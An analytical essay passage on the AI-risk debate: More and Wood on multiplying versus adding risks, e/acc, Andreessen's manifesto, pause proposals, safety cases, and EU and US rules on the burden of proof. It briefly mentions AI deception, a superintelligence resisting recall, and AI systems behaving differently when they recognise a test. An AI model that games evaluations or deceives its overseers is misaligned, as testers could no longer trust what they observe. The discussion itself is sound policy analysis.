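In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The *FLI open letter*, whose signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, pointed out that society had paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects. Max More responded with an essay called "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". The futurist David Wood criticised the essay on his blog (Wood 2023, in *The rise of AI*), and More replied in the comments three days later.

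More's essay had used a list by the writer Rohit Krishnan of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe. The AI would have to be really intelligent, agentic, able to act in the world, uncontrollable, unique, alien in its morality, self-improving and deceptive. If all eight are necessary and independent, the probability of catastrophe is the product of their probabilities:

| Probability of each condition | Probability of all eight |
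|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 80 percent | 17 percent |
| 90 percent | 43 percent |

Wood objected that AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, so people should add the probabilities of these routes instead of multiplying probabilities. Four independent routes with a 5 percent chance each give a total risk of about 19 percent. The two methods are compatible, since each route may have its own conditions, but those conditions are unlikely to be independent. For example, a system that is intelligent and agentic is more likely to be able to deceive people. By late 2026, at least two of the eight conditions are hardly in doubt, because AI systems work as agents and act in the world through computers.

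Max More conceded that multiplying had made him uneasy and said he had ended up listing obstacles to disaster instead. He accepted Wood's method for AI risks in general but thought his own approach still mostly suited the specific case of AI doom.

Their other disagreement was about regulation. Wood wanted regulators to tolerate errors that cause local harm but not those that risk ruin for everyone. More replied that saying regulation could be better was easy, but that agencies follow their own incentives and often end up serving the industries they regulate. He cited American nuclear regulation as an example of the harm agencies do. He opposed a central "Department of AI" and preferred liability, product recalls and insurance. He also denied wanting AI as fast as possible, since his measures would slow its development compared with doing nothing.

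This is more cautious than More's call for acceleration in 2000, but he keeps the presumption of freedom and the distrust of the state. His point about agencies is good, but it does not answer Wood's point about ruin, because a company cannot recall a superintelligence that resists and lawsuits are impossible after human extinction.

On 9 January 2026, More discussed AI online with Yudkowsky, Vita-More and Sandberg, all veterans of the Extropian email list. The announcement, *AI and Human Change*, gives the proactionary principle as More's position, so the link to the principle is documented in this case. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he argued that everyone is dying of ageing and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could help prevent it. He had made a similar argument about "serial extinction" in 2000. Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States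 and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that defied it. Other participants preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards.

More's own forecasts weaken his argument about ageing. In his conversation with Turing Church, he doubted that current AI designs would soon lead to superintelligence or solve ageing, and he said that people often adopt new technology slowly. If he is right, current AI is less dangerous than Yudkowsky believes, but pausing it would also cause far fewer deaths.

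### Effective accelerationism and Andreessen's manifesto

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022. Its best-known founder posted as Beff Jezos until December 2023, when Forbes identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon, founder of the computing company Extropic. The founders start from the contested idea in physics that matter supplied with energy tends to arrange itself to use more of it. They see life, markets and intelligence as increasingly effective ways of doing this. They conclude that civilisation should grow as fast as it can, and they oppose attempts to slow AI.

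Even if the physics is right, it does not show that growth is good. A tumour also captures energy and grows, and its growth is harmful.

The name of Verdon's company closely resembles the Extropians' word for order and growth, but that alone does not show that he drew on their work. A veteran of the Extropian list endorsed e/acc in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), and More, in *Extropic Thoughts*, announced an essay on the movement in November 2024. This shows that Extropians took an interest in e/acc, but not that they inspired it. The two movements also value different things. More cares about what individuals can become, and in 2000 he expected people to merge with their machines, whereas the founders of e/acc said they had no special loyalty to biological life.

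Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* argues that accelerationism has almost the same vision of the future as effective altruism, the philanthropic movement to which many advocates of AI safety belong. It places both far from people who study the harm AI already does. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes both philosophies as a thin veneer over Silicon Valley's old impulses. These criticisms are reasons for suspicion, but they do not show which side is right about the risk.

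The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm has invested in many AI companies, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He argues that technology is the main source of growth, that growth improves lives, and that AI can save lives. He concludes that people will die if AI is slowed, and calls those deaths "a form of murder". Like the Extropians' versions, his argument leaves out the deaths that AI itself might cause. Murder is also a harsher charge than the "complicity" More alleged in 2000, because it normally implies an intent to kill.

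Andreessen also calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral." He writes that it was invented to prevent the spread of civilian nuclear power, but the principle began with West German pollution rules.

In 2000, More accepted that runaway AI was a real danger and that people might have to give up a few designs, whereas Andreessen puts "existential risk" on a list of hostile ideas. Andreessen's "patron saints" include Beff Jezos, Kurzweil and Kelly, but not More. Kurzweil and Kelly both had ties to the Extropians, so Andreessen may have absorbed some of More's ideas from them, though he does not say so.

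| Case | Main demand | Connection with More or the Extropians |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation principle (2013) | Officials assess what rules cost in lost innovation | Resemblance only |
| Thierer (2014) | Experiments are allowed unless opponents prove serious harm | Documented debt to Wildavsky; none established to More |
| Effective accelerationism (2022) | Nobody slows AI or growth | Resemblance only, though an Extropian veteran endorsed it |
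| More on AI (2023 onward) | Freedom is presumed, with liability for harm | Documented; the principle is his own |
| Andreessen (2023) | Nobody slows AI | Resemblance only; he names Kurzweil and Kelly |

### Why AI might be an exception

Supporters of a pause want developers to bear the burden of proof, at least for the most powerful systems. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a moratorium on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus and public support. Max Tegmark, a founder of the institute, debated the proposal with the policy analyst Dean Ball in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* (2025). The institute's demand is as strong as the Wingspread Statement's, but it covers one technology instead of every activity that might do harm.

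Their main reason is that people may not be able to learn from the first serious failure. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in March 2023 that the critical thresholds may not be obvious, and that a laboratory might cross them without noticing. He thought a six-month pause was far too little. He also argues that engineers cannot inspect today's models well enough to know why they behave as they do. The Mindplex report replies that people are black boxes to one another too. That is true, but people have roughly equal abilities and can restrain one another, which might not be possible with a superintelligence.

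Another reason, given by a speaker on the podcast Clearer Thinking, is that whoever had far more advanced AI would probably gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. This supports an international agreement, though a government that distrusts its rivals could take it as a reason to race.

Some researchers want AI developers to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases from operators of offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the method to AI. In their version, a developer could argue that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

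This partly answers Bailey's complaint that nobody can prove a technology safe, because an assessor can accept a good argument that falls short of proof. But an argument from inability stops holding as systems improve, and a model that behaves well in 3,000 tests could still have a true failure rate of about 0.1 percent, as with the caterpillars. At that rate, a system that handles a billion requests a day would fail a million times. AI systems also sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test.

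Collier and Crawford, in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, debate the same question in a friendlier tone. Jason Crawford, a writer in the "progress" movement, wants companies to test models thoroughly before release and monitor them afterwards. But he opposes agencies that would have to approve AI systems, especially if they required systems to be "proven safe". He also rejects licences for chips and training runs, partly because some proposals would require a frightening amount of surveillance. The Extropians had raised the same worry about Joy's plan.

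Crawford prefers not to put a probability on an AI catastrophe because there are too many unknowns. Clara Collier replies that the arguments for concern come from observations of existing technology and cover only the next few years or decades, so it is a strong claim that nobody can say anything about them. She agrees that the United States made a terrible mistake by overregulating nuclear power. She adds that much safety work consists of building things, such as secure machines for DNA synthesis and systems that detect viruses in wastewater. Crawford supports such work, but he thinks people who talk about steering technology seldom say what to do in a particular field and easily end up making general calls for a pause.

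*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues against treating AI as an exception. It reasons that if AI comes to produce most economic growth, stopping it would be almost the same as stopping technology altogether, so a pause now is like a pause on electricity in 1880. This shows that the economic loss from a long pause could become very large, but not that the danger is small, and nobody in 1880 had reason to think that electricity might kill everyone. A ban on superintelligence would also leave people free to use the AI they already have.

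Some defenders of human enhancement now support limits on AI. Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, still favors gradual, democratic enhancement but opposes creating completely alien machine minds. He draws on the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argued that radically enhanced people would threaten everyone else's autonomy even if they meant well. Hughes thinks this argument applies to machines rather than to enhanced people.

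*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has signatories as different as the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, presents them as a coalition from across the political spectrum. This alliance is rather like the precautionary side that Fuller predicted, although it formed around AI rather than technology in general.

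### The burden of proof in late 2026

Both principles have had some influence on European AI policy. *Comments to the European Commission Regarding the European Innovation Act* (2025), by the pro-innovation American think tank ITIF, argues that the precautionary principle guides the AI Act and other digital laws, and that these laws raise costs and delay products. This criticism is most accurate for the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants, because the provider has to show that the system meets the requirements before selling it. These rules were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of them until as late as December 2027.

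The rules for general-purpose models are lighter. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce serious risks but do not need approval before release. The Commission can later demand changes or restrict a model. The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, is more cautious and cites the precautionary principle as especially relevant to risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

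The United States has mostly left the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked an order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". In December Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

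California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents, but not to convince an official that a model is safe. Montana's Right to Compute Act, also from 2025, comes closest to More's rule. It requires any state restriction on people's use of computers for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The act does not cite More, so here too the similarity does not establish that he influenced it.

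| Measure | What the developer must do before release | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Show that the system meets the requirements | The developer, once the duties apply |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general models | Assess and reduce serious risks | The developer documents; the Commission must justify a restriction |
| California's frontier AI law | Publish a safety plan and a report on the model | The state, if it alleges a violation |
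| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Nothing, in most cases | The state, for any restriction |

Suppose a laboratory finishes a powerful general model and cannot tell from its tests whether the model would help someone make a pathogen. In California, the laboratory may release the model after publishing the required documents, unless its own safety plan forbids it. In the EU, it must also take steps to reduce the risk, and if it signed the code, it must first judge the remaining risk acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty. Neither law requires an independent body to approve the release.
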